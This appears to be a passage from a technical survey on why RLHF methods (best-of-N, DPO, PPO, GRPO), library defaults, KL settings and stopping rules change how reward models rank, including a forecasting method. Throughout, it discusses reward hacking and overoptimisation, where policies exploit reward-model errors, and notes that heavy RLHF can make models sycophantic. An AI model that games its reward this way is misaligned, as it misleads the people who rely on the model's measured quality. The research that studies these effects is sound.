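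Best-of-N selects from the initial policy's answers and DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas PPO, RLOO and GRPO keep sampling new answers from the policy as it changes. A reward model that scores the initial answers accurately but later ones inaccurately could therefore rank above another reward model with best-of-N but below it with PPO.

The methods also differ in what they do with the same scores. As *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows, best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by

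N · F^(N−1),

where F is the share of the policy's answers that score lower, assuming no ties. With N = 4, the median answer becomes half as likely and an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 3.9 times as likely, whatever the gaps between their scores. KL-penalised training multiplies the probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), which depends on the gaps.

That difference can reverse a ranking. The policy from the reward variance example writes three answers, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

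| Reward model | Scores | True reward with best-of-4 | True reward after KL-penalised training at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right order, small gaps | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.53 | 0.76 |
| One pair wrong, large gaps | 0.1, 0, 2 | 1.19 | 1.40 |

The best-of-4 column is consistent with the proof by Razin and colleagues that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. The first reward model would also be the better choice for DPO if the scores were used only to pick the better answer in each pair. GRPO would undo the compression by standardising the scores.

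Real reward models can also rank differently in different experiments. Frick and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Dou and colleagues used PPO to train the same model, and four reward models appear in both experiments.

| Reward model | Arena score after DPO (1178 before) | Change in benchmark average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 1204 | +0.70 |
| Skywork, 8B | 1176 | +1.86 |
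| InternLM2, 20B | 1173 | +0.34 |
| Skywork, 27B | 1173 | +2.08 |

Of the four reward models, the one that ranked first with DPO ranked third with PPO, and the one that ranked first with PPO tied for last place when used with DPO. The training method may not be the cause, because human voters judged the DPO policies, while the PPO policies were scored on 20 benchmarks. The Skywork models in the two comparisons may also be different releases. But a developer who wants to run PPO shouldn't assume that a ranking from DPO holds.

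Training methods are easier to compare within one experiment. In the RewardBench 2 runs, best-of-16 and PPO results correlated at −0.54 across the 14 reward models without flipped labels, mostly because the Llama Instruct group did well with one method and badly with the other. Among the nine good reward models from the policy's own lineage, the correlation was −0.11. RLOO and GRPO are much more similar methods, but in Razin and colleagues' experiments, RM-Tulu-V2-8B's clear lead on the fine-tuned Llama policy under RLOO disappeared under GRPO.

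One older experiment, in *RS-DPO* (2024), did find agreement between training methods. It used two Pythia-based reward models, trained on different amounts of preference data, to improve Llama-2-7B with three methods: PPO, rejection sampling (which fine-tunes the policy on its own highest-scoring answers) and RS-DPO itself (which builds DPO pairs from sampled answers whose scores differ enough). The same reward model was better under all three. With only two reward models, this would happen by chance one time in four, so it is weak evidence that rankings carry over from one method to another.

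The choice of reward model mattered most for PPO. *RS-DPO* presents this as a sign that its own method is more robust. It also notes that weaker reward models tend to produce scores close to the mean, which would weaken PPO training at a fixed β even if they ranked answers equally well.

How well a method is set up also matters. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* why DPO was beating PPO on academic benchmarks. They identified the factors that PPO's performance depended on, then got PPO to beat DPO and the other methods on every task they tried, from dialogue to code generation. A reward model tested in a poorly configured PPO run could therefore look useless for reasons unrelated to its scores.

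### Starting the value model

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 20 implementation details from a reproduction of an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts. The team trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds each. The models are now outdated, but current software still uses the recipe.

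They started the value model as a copy of the reward model, expecting this to improve the policy's first updates. In their own example, however, a reward model's outputs at most tokens before the end of a summary were between about −7 and −4, although it gave the finished summary 0.65. A value model copied from it would start by predicting far too low a score, so every token would appear several points better than expected unless PPO whitened the advantages.

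In 2026, Nikulkov froze the policy for the first 25 steps to let the value model catch up before the policy started to learn. The resulting policy did clearly worse than policies trained from the start, because it learned nothing from those 25 steps of data. The warm-up might have done better in a comparison with equal numbers of policy updates. These runs also used λ = 1, where errors in the value model add noise to the advantages without biasing them, so a warm-up was less likely to help. It might help more at λ = 0.95.

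Nikulkov had more success with the reward models he had trained to predict their own final score throughout an answer. One of these could serve as the value model without further training. This reduced peak GPU memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, and the policy did about as well when another reward model scored its answers.

Comparing reward models is harder when each run copies its value model from the reward model under test instead of starting from a shared checkpoint. A reward model with sensible outputs partway through an answer then has an advantage, even if its final scores are no better. A developer who plans to build the value model that way should count this advantage in the reward model's favour.

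### Whitening, clipping and unfinished answers

The PPO detail that Huang and colleagues switched on and off was reward whitening. It replaces each token's reward r with

r′ = (r − m)/s + m,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the minibatch. With whitening, the policies wrote shorter summaries and a GPT judge preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so the lower win rate came mainly from the change in length.

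The formula may explain the shorter summaries. Suppose every answer has 50 tokens and a score of 3 at the end, with no KL penalty. The mean reward per token is then 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.42. A token whose reward was 0 now gets −0.06/0.42 + 0.06, or about −0.08, so each extra token slightly lowers the total reward. Ten extra tokens lower it as much as losing 0.35 points of the original score would. If the answers scored −3 instead, each extra token would add 0.08. Whether the policy learns to be brief or wordy would then depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. This only happens if the code gives no reward to the empty positions after an answer ends. If those positions get the same adjustment, most of the effect cancels.

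The effect of clipping scores also depends on the reward model's zero point. The *RL Training Guide* for OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, gives a default range of −10 to 10 for raw rewards. Clipping to this range is harmless for a reward model centred on 0, but if a model's ordinary scores run from 9 to 14, it gives most good answers the same score of 10.

Unfinished answers need a special rule because the reward model learned to score only complete ones. Huang and colleagues replaced the score of any summary without an end token with −1. The PPO trainer in TRL, a library documented in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, can subtract a fixed penalty from the score instead. OpenRLHF offers replacement or multiplication by a number between 0 and 1. The rules have quite different effects on positive and negative scores:

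| Rule for an unfinished answer | A score of 3 becomes | A score of −3 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Subtract 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Only subtraction lowers the score in both cases. The other two rules can reward a policy for never finishing, which is a realistic risk early in training. Huang and colleagues show two summaries from their smallest SFT model that their largest reward model scored at −3.4 and −4.0, well below the −1 given to an unfinished summary. Their policies still learned to end their summaries. A weakness of subtraction is that it starts from the reward model's score at an ordinary token, where that score means little.

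### The KL term

Software can't calculate the exact KL divergence over all possible answers, so it estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens. Let u be the reference policy's probability for a token divided by the policy's. Three common estimators are

k1 = −log u, k2 = ½(log u)², k3 = u − 1 − log u.

k1 is the natural choice when the KL penalty is part of the reward, since its average is exactly the KL divergence. It doesn't work as a separate loss term, because its gradient lowers the log-probability of every sampled token with equal weight, and these effects average to zero over the policy's own answers. OpenRLHF therefore recommends k2 or k3 in that case.

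The two losses don't restrain the policy equally, even with the same β. The table shows the values for one sampled token and how strongly each loss pulls the token's log-probability back towards the reference policy's.

| Policy's probability compared with the reference | k2 | k3 | Pull with k2 | Pull with k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 2.65 | 1.40 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| A tenth as high | 2.65 | 6.70 | 2.30 | 9.00 |

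The k3 penalty is fairly small when the policy raises the probability of a favoured token, but large when the policy abandons tokens that the reference policy uses. The policy rarely samples those abandoned tokens, so the large penalty comes in occasional bursts. A reward model that gives high scores mainly to one kind of answer could therefore move a policy further under k3 than under k2.

Huang and colleagues also had to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token a different probability each time, which makes the KL estimate unreliable and moves PPO's probability ratio away from 1 before any update.

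### Averaging the loss, and length penalties

An implementation has to combine the losses of all tokens in a batch. Suppose a batch has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 300. Averaging within each answer first gives the two answers equal weight, so a token in the long answer counts a third as much as a token in the short one. Averaging over all 400 tokens gives every token the same weight, so the long answer gets three quarters of the total weight.

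Averaging the loss over the tokens in each answer weakens the per-token penalty for long bad answers, which makes it easier for answers to grow, but it also weakens the per-token reinforcement for long good ones. Which effect is larger depends on whether the reward model tends to score long answers above or below average. Two reward models that score long answers differently could therefore change rank when the averaging method changes.

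The effect of an explicit length penalty depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. OpenRLHF can lower the reward of answers that come close to the length limit, with a default penalty factor of 1. A one-point penalty usually outweighs any other difference between answers if the scores for a prompt typically spread over half a point, but it has little effect if they spread over ten.

### Defaults in current libraries

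Few developers choose all of these details themselves. Hugging Face bases TRL's experimental PPO trainer on the recipe of Huang and colleagues. The table compares that recipe with the documentation of OpenRLHF 0.10.2 and verl, another open-source library. For verl, the general options come from its *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* page, and the more detailed values come from the older release 0.4.1.

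| Setting | Huang and colleagues | OpenRLHF | verl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001, for the separate loss term |
| Place of the KL term | In the reward | In the reward, or optionally in the loss | In the reward or the loss; the loss term is off by default |
| KL estimator | k1 | k1 in the reward; k2 or k3 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
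| Policy's learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the main example | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The clip range is the only setting on which all three agree, and it often has little effect on language models. The KL coefficients matter far more. In the earlier example of two answers whose scores differ by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the better-scoring one about 7 times as likely at β = 0.05, but about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. Training usually stops long before it reaches that policy, but at β = 0.01 the policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes much more.

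Other defaults also differ. Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.95 and made four passes over each batch. OpenRLHF sets λ to 1, and verl makes one pass. A researcher who reports only "PPO with default settings" therefore omits much of what could decide a close comparison.

To test whether the choice of library changes the ranking of reward models, one could run several reward models through two libraries, first with each library's defaults and then with matched settings. Hugging Face did something similar with a single reward model to check TRL's trainer, using TRL to run PPO on the 1-billion-parameter SFT and reward models from Huang and colleagues. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the resulting policy had a preference rate of 64.7%, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model.

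This confirms that the reward model can improve a policy in a second codebase. It doesn't show whether a ranking of reward models would stay the same there, and TRL's code follows the original recipe so closely that large differences would be surprising. The original runs also varied widely. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs moved very far from the SFT model, to KL divergences of around 50 and 85. They earned high rewards, but their policies had started omitting the spaces between words, and the GPT judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Attributing a difference to the library would therefore require running several seeds in each one.

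### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Two libraries with identical settings can train a model differently because of how they generate answers. Most libraries use one program, such as vLLM, to sample answers quickly and another to calculate the updates. Both programs load the same weights, but they add up numbers in a different order and sometimes at a different precision. The resulting rounding errors lead them to assign different probabilities to the same token.

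*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the sampler's most likely next token was "that", while the trainer's was a colon followed by a blank line. Such cases are rare, and the average difference in log-probability between the sampler and the trainer is small. In some batches, however, the largest difference is close to 1, which means that their probabilities for the same token differ by a factor of about 2.7.

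PPO's clipping doesn't correct for differences between the probabilities that the trainer and the sampler calculate from the same weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the update ratio, which PPO clips, from the mismatch ratio, which compares the trainer's probability for a token at the time of sampling with the sampler's. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.100, the trainer calculated 0.130 from the same weights, and an update then raised the trainer's probability to 0.143. The update ratio is 1.1, within the usual limits, but the token's probability is now 1.43 times what it was in the sampler.

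The study that includes the Qwen3-8B example introduced VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, to measure the damage. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on mathematics with REINFORCE, once with vLLM as the sampler and once with VeXact. With vLLM, the policy improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 on the training problems and from 0.293 to 0.067 on AIME 2024 competition problems. With VeXact, the same two rewards reached 0.753 and 0.534.

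GRPO runs on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B also failed with vLLM, while the training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. In the vLLM run where the trainer recalculated the old probabilities itself, the reward fell to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. Using the sampler's probabilities instead prevented the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The estimated KL divergence between successive policies, the usual warning sign, looked normal for the first 700 steps of the run with recalculated probabilities, even though the reward was already falling.

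These were mathematics runs with checkable answers, and most lasted many hundreds of steps, while the reward-model comparison in *EnGRICH* lasted only 100. Short RLHF runs may therefore end before the mismatch causes visible harm, although the same study found an effect in the first ten steps of another run. In that run, 17.3% of the tokens' log-probabilities moved in the opposite direction from their advantage with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

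Developers can reduce the mismatch at its source or correct for it in the update. According to *FP8-RL* (2026), Qi and colleagues argued that a root cause is rounding in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. They also argued that using the more precise FP16 format in both programs makes them agree much better. A common correction multiplies each token's update by the mismatch ratio, with a cap on extreme values. OpenRLHF offers this correction, but it is off by default.

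Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the right correction depends on the cause of the mismatch. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle, with two kinds of faulty sampler. One ran at low (8-bit) precision. The other kept the initial weights throughout, an extreme version of what happens when a library samples new answers before receiving the latest update. The table gives accuracy on new puzzles, averaged over the runs.

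| Correction | Low-precision sampler | Sampler with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Capped ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped ratio and score centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The initial model scored 8.2%, and training without a mismatch raised this to 46.5%. Score centring subtracts the average direction in which the sampler's tokens would push the weights. It worked well with the low-precision sampler, but the policy scored far lower when the sampler used old weights. PPO's failure with old weights depends partly on the reference policy used for clipping, since PPO did not fail in a similar test with a different reference.

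The mismatch between the sampler and the trainer can affect some reward models more than others, even when every run uses the same software. The error from low precision stays roughly constant during training, but the error from old weights grows with each update. A reward model that produces larger updates moves the policy further from the sampler's weights in the same number of steps. It could then rank lower because its run became unstable, even though its scores were better. Recording the mismatch ratio in every run would make this easier to detect, and sending new weights to the sampler after every update would make it easier to avoid.

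### Tokenizers and the choice of reward models

Software also limits which reward models researchers test. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each a number, and different model families number their tokens differently. If a library passes the policy's token numbers directly to a reward model from another family, the reward model receives meaningless input.

When the policy and the reward model use different tokenizers, the answer has to be converted back into text and retokenized with the reward model's tokenizer. OpenRLHF passes text to custom reward functions, so any reward model can work with it. The conversion still has to restore the conversation format and end token that the reward model expects. Without the right end token, the score is almost meaningless, and the run would not report an error.

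If a PPO value model is copied from a reward model whose tokenizer differs from the policy's, it will make predictions at points in the text that don't match the policy's tokens. Developers can avoid this by starting the value model from the policy's own checkpoint. Methods without a value model, such as GRPO, don't have this problem, which is one reason GRPO made it simple for Rufus-Air to combine a GLM policy with a Qwen reward model.

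Tests across families are still possible, as the 28 PPO runs of Dou and colleagues show, but they take more work. When researchers avoid that work, as the RewardBench 2 team did, they identify only the best of the reward models that were easy to connect.

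## Does the ranking change with the length and strength of training?

Even with the same training method and software, which of two reward models ranks higher can depend on when training stops. One may raise quality quickly until the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors, while the other raises quality more slowly but for longer. If their gold-reward curves cross, the first reward model ranks higher after a short run but lower after a long one.

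### How gold reward rises and falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the overoptimisation they saw with their 6-billion-parameter gold model. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, and most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. They measured how far the policy had moved as d = √KL, where KL is its divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold reward was then approximately

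R(d) = d(α − b·d) for best-of-N, and

R(d) = d(α − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes how fast gold reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly the gains fall off with distance. Gao and colleagues call the second coefficient β, but the formulas here use b to avoid confusion with the unrelated β that sets the KL penalty.

Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2b) under the best-of-N formula and at d = exp(α/b − 1) under the reinforcement learning formula. In the reinforcement learning case, the gain at the peak is b·d, and it falls to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

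These formulas summarise measurements and don't follow from a theory. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits policies trained with DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

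Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Random errors lower α because some of the selection favours answers that scored well by luck. Errors on unfamiliar answers raise b because the policy moves further from the answers the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep favouring length well beyond the point where it helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

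### Larger reward models and more data

In the PPO runs, a single value of α fitted proxy reward models of every size, while b fell as the models got larger. Two curves with the same α and different b don't cross at any KL above 1, so these experiments don't show the ranking changing with the length of training. The curves can cross later only if the reward models also differ in α, which might happen if they were trained on different data or with different methods. Razin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their Pythia runs, where training on a proxy did better than training on the gold reward at first but levelled off sooner.

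The amount of data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes barely improved on guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Using four times as much data raised the gold reward substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference to it.

Aouad and colleagues found a clearer pattern in 2026. They prove, for a simplified model of answer selection, that the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as

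√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and K is the KL divergence allowed. In their experiments, the peak gain closely followed √log M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as much data increases it by only 40%.

The result also implies that the KL limit should grow with log M, by about 2.3 units for every tenfold increase in comparisons. If two reward models were trained on very different amounts of data, stopping both policies at the same KL can therefore end one run too early or the other too late.

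This result has two limitations. First, for the smallest reward models, log M fitted the peaks almost as well as the square root of log M, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2%. Second, Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates KL-penalised training. They leave policy training for future work.

### Two reward models whose curves cross

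Suppose reward model A has α = 1.2 and b = 0.45, and reward model B has α = 0.8 and b = 0.25. These are invented values. A makes fewer random errors, but B copes better with unfamiliar answers. The reinforcement learning formula gives these gains in gold reward:

| KL divergence from the initial policy | Policy trained with A | Policy trained with B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 2.38 | 1.99 |
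| 55 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 2.24 |
| 225 | −0.28 | 1.84 |

The curves cross where 1.2 − 0.45·log d = 0.8 − 0.25·log d, which gives log d = 2 and a KL of about 55. A is better below that point and B above it. A's peak of 2.38, at a KL of 28, is slightly higher than B's peak of 2.26, at a KL of 81. By a KL of 225, A has made the policy worse than it was before training, while B's policy has kept most of its gain.

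### Alike in best-of-N, different under PPO

Best-of-N may not show which reward model will behave like A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training a reward model on preferences that people disagree about. The reward models started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For the policy experiments, they were trained on about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair.

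The simplest two were ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models. One learned from soft labels, meaning the share of annotators who preferred each answer, and the other from the majority's choice alone. A third, the Gaussian reward model, gives each answer an average score r and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 92%. If both are 2, it is only 64%.

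Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying every r and s by the same number leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so preferences alone can't determine the scale of the scores. Their method adds two "anchor" labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. The labels came from another reward model or from a DeepSeek model acting as judge.

They then used each reward model to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with PPO on 20,000 examples, with a batch size of 64 and a KL coefficient of 0.02. UltraRM-13b, a larger public reward model, provided the gold reward on 500 held-out prompts. The best-of-N test used the same prompts and gold reward model, with N up to 64.

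| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy on PPE's human votes | Gold reward with best-of-N | Gold reward during PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | Similar to the next two | No rapid decline |
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | Similar | Rapid decline |
| Gaussian | 73.2% | 57.7% | Similar | Rapid decline |
| Gaussian with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | Higher | High and stable |

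Fang and colleagues plot the gold rewards as curves, so the last two columns give only their shape. Of the first three reward models, only the one with the lowest RewardBench accuracy didn't degrade quickly. That model ranked first in accuracy on PPE's human votes, but with three models this agreement could easily be luck.

Fang and colleagues attribute the declines to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits mistakes in the reward model. Stronger training may be part of the explanation. They found that majority labels produce wider score gaps than soft labels, and the scale of the Gaussian scores is arbitrary. Their PPO settings list one KL coefficient and no rescaling of the scores, so the KL penalty would have been weaker relative to the reward for models with wider gaps. Best-of-N ignores scale, which would explain why the same reward models gave similar results under it. Plotting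 gold reward against KL would help separate the two explanations. If the curves for soft and majority labels coincided, the majority-label run would differ only in having reached a higher KL.

The anchored reward models had another advantage because their anchors carry information from stronger models. The Skywork reward model that supplied one set of anchors scored 93.1% on RewardBench. The experiment therefore supports the claim that best-of-N can miss a later collapse more strongly than the claim that modelling disagreement prevents one.

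### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers can also respond to overoptimisation by training in rounds. After each round, they collect preferences on the policy's new answers, retrain the reward model and resume training. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k equal rounds raises the final gold reward by b·d·log k, if α and b stay the same across rounds and the distances covered in each round add up to d.

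Retraining between rounds could reverse a ranking, because it helps more when a reward model has a larger b. With the invented reward models, a single run to d = 9 gives 1.90 for A and 2.26 for B, while three rounds that each cover a distance of 3 give 6.35 for A and 4.73 for B. A developer who plans to retrain often might therefore prefer A, even though B scores higher in a single run.

Real gains are unlikely to add up so neatly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a Pythia policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. Most configurations had eight random seeds, far more than is usual in this field.

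In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL if the policy restarted from the SFT checkpoint each round. Training the reward model on preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. But the improvements flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every configuration.

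When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, an overoptimised policy was hard to recover. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because its answers had lost the variety needed for further learning. In a comparison over several rounds without restarts, a reward model can therefore score poorly in round four because of damage done to the policy in round one.

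Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining the reward model can even reinforce its mistakes. The reward model is retrained on the policy's answers, so the policy influences its own future scores, and standard algorithms don't account for that influence. The policy can settle on poor answers that score well, and feedback on those answers can strengthen the errors behind the high scores. They prove their results under strong assumptions, including that the reward model always has a single best fit to its data.

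This doesn't necessarily contradict the improvement Wolf and colleagues measured. In the small networks Gauthier and colleagues tested, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Wolf and colleagues likewise got better results with their larger reward model. The ranking over several rounds may therefore depend on how well each reward model learns from new data, which a single run can't measure.

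Training in several rounds also makes it harder to measure how far the policy has moved. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how, in iterative DPO, each round's policy usually becomes the next round's reference, so any bias it has picked up carries over into the next objective. Suppose three rounds each end at a KL of 10 from their own reference. If the distances add up in d = √KL, the policy ends at a KL of 90 from where it began, and reporting only the last round's KL would greatly understate how far it moved.

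### Where to stop

To compare stopping rules, suppose A's scores are more spread out, so its policy moves twice as fast as B's. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows at a steady rate. Let d grow by 0.03 per step with A and by 0.015 with B.

| Stopping rule | Gain with A | Gain with B | What the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
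| After 100 steps | 2.12 | 1.05 | Fast early learning |
| After 400 steps | 0.98 | 2.11 | Gains that last for 400 steps |
| At a KL of 25 | 2.38 | 1.99 | Large gains close to the initial policy |
| At a KL of 100 | 1.64 | 2.24 | Reliable scores far from the initial policy |
| Best checkpoint in 600 steps | 2.38 | 2.26 | A high peak, however brief |
| Final checkpoint after 600 steps | −1.81 | 2.26 | Resistance to overoptimisation |

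When the developer has a fixed compute budget, the natural choice is to compare policies after the same number of training steps. But this rule favors reward models that improve the policy faster, and that speed may come only from the scale of their scores. The ranking may also change with the number of steps. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), one effect of editing a reward model later reversed, even though the measurements covered only 200 steps.

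Comparing policies at equal KL removes the difference in speed, but if the curves cross, the winner still depends on the KL chosen. In the example, A wins at any limit below 55 and B wins at any limit above it. It is then fairest to report the whole curve for each reward model, with the range of KL in which each one leads.

Picking the best checkpoint makes sense if the developer will be able to find it again. That requires evaluating checkpoints throughout training with a judge independent of the reward model, and a judge that shares the reward model's biases will pick a checkpoint that is too late. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also warns that too much RLHF can make a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid even when no measurement shows reward hacking.

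Choosing the checkpoint by its score on the test tasks is worse, because it removes the collapse from the results. The published gain for A would be 2.38, and readers would not see that the same run ended at −1.81. A developer who copied the recipe but trained for the full 600 steps would get a policy worse than the one they started with. Choosing the checkpoint on validation prompts can also hide the collapse, unless the final score is reported beside the best one.

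Comparing policies at the final checkpoint shows the collapse, but the result depends on an arbitrary run length and penalizes A even if any competent developer would have stopped earlier. Reporting the range of steps in which the policy stays within 10% of its peak gain also helps. That range is about 104 to 261 steps for A and 353 to 890 for B. A developer using B can therefore misjudge when to stop by many more steps, but B's peak is 5% lower and takes over three times as many steps to reach.

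A run with a smaller policy may help locate the KL at which a larger policy's gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one from the same reward model, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. They compared only these two policy sizes, so the larger policy's peak still needs to be checked directly.

### What changing the KL coefficient equalises

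Raising the KL coefficient has an effect similar to stopping earlier. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, runs with different coefficients followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and a larger coefficient only made the run settle at an earlier point on it. The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but gold reward did not measurably improve. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to the other training settings.

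If that holds, a larger coefficient could improve A's result by keeping its policy near a KL of 28, but it couldn't make A's curve the same shape as B's. Adjusting the coefficient during training to reach a target KL, as Ziegler and colleagues did, equalises how far the two policies move from their starting point, whereas using one fixed coefficient for both reward models doesn't.

Two policies at the same KL distance from their starting point can still differ in how much their behaviour has changed. A policy can move away from its starting point in ways that don't affect the reward, while a small change of the right kind can alter its behaviour a great deal. KL also adds up over tokens. If training changes each token by an average of 0.05 units of KL, the total is 10 units for a 200-token answer and 20 for a 400-token answer. A policy trained with a reward model that favours long answers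 therefore reaches a given KL limit sooner, even if it has changed no more per token than a policy trained with another reward model.

Average KL can also hide differences between prompts. An average of 10 could come from a KL of 10 on every prompt, or from a KL of 100 on a tenth of them and 0 on the rest. In the second case, the policy may already have overoptimised on that tenth while the average still looks safe. Measuring KL and gold reward separately for each kind of prompt would reveal this.

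KL is an especially poor scale for comparing different training methods. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so at a KL of 3, best-of-N would be nearly finished when PPO had hardly begun. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although PPO eventually reached a higher peak in gold reward. Proxy reward works as a scale only within one reward model, because different reward models score in different units.

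## Can policy improvement be forecast without running the training?

To make a forecast, a developer can sample answers from the policy they are about to train, since general benchmarks don't contain these samples. The developer scores the answers with the current reward model and with a possible replacement, then checks which answers score higher or lower with the replacement. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* turns the two sets of scores into a prediction and tests it on dozens of training runs. The method predicts changes in behaviour, such as longer answers or more headings, more reliably than changes in quality.

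### Why a covariance predicts the first change

Let f be any feature that can be measured on an answer, such as its length. Suppose one training step multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η·A), where A is the answer's advantage and η is a small step size. For small η, exp(η·A) is close to 1 + η·A. The advantages for a prompt average zero, so the probabilities still add up to 1, and the new average of the feature is

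E[f·(1 + η·A)] = E[f] + η·E[f·A] = E[f] + η·Cov(f, r).

The covariance appears because the advantage is the score r minus the prompt's average score. The old reward model would therefore change the feature by η·Cov(f, r_old) and the new one by η·Cov(f, r_new). Writing Δr for the new score minus the old score, the difference between the two policies after several steps is roughly

change in the average of f ≈ κ·Cov(f, Δr),

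where κ is about η times the number of steps. The covariance is taken over answers to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts.

Suppose a policy writes four equally likely answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The average length is 250 and the average score change is 0. Multiplying each answer's distance from the average length by its score change gives 45, 5, 5 and 45, so the covariance is 100 / 4 = 25. Because the covariance is positive, length should rise, and with κ at 0.1 the forecast increase is 2.5 tokens.

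The formula works only for small changes. With κ at 10, it gives an average length of 500 tokens, longer than any of the four answers, while multiplying the probabilities by exp(10·Δr) gives 384. Real training also doesn't follow the assumed step exactly, because a language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so making one answer more likely affects similar ones. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the covariance is still a good guide.

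### Fifty-four runs with edited reward models

The researchers used a 1.7-billion-parameter policy fine-tuned from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They started from six parent policies, each already trained for 600 steps with RLOO on a small reward model. The parents' answers were heavily formatted, averaging 16.5 headings or bold phrases and 15.5 list markers.

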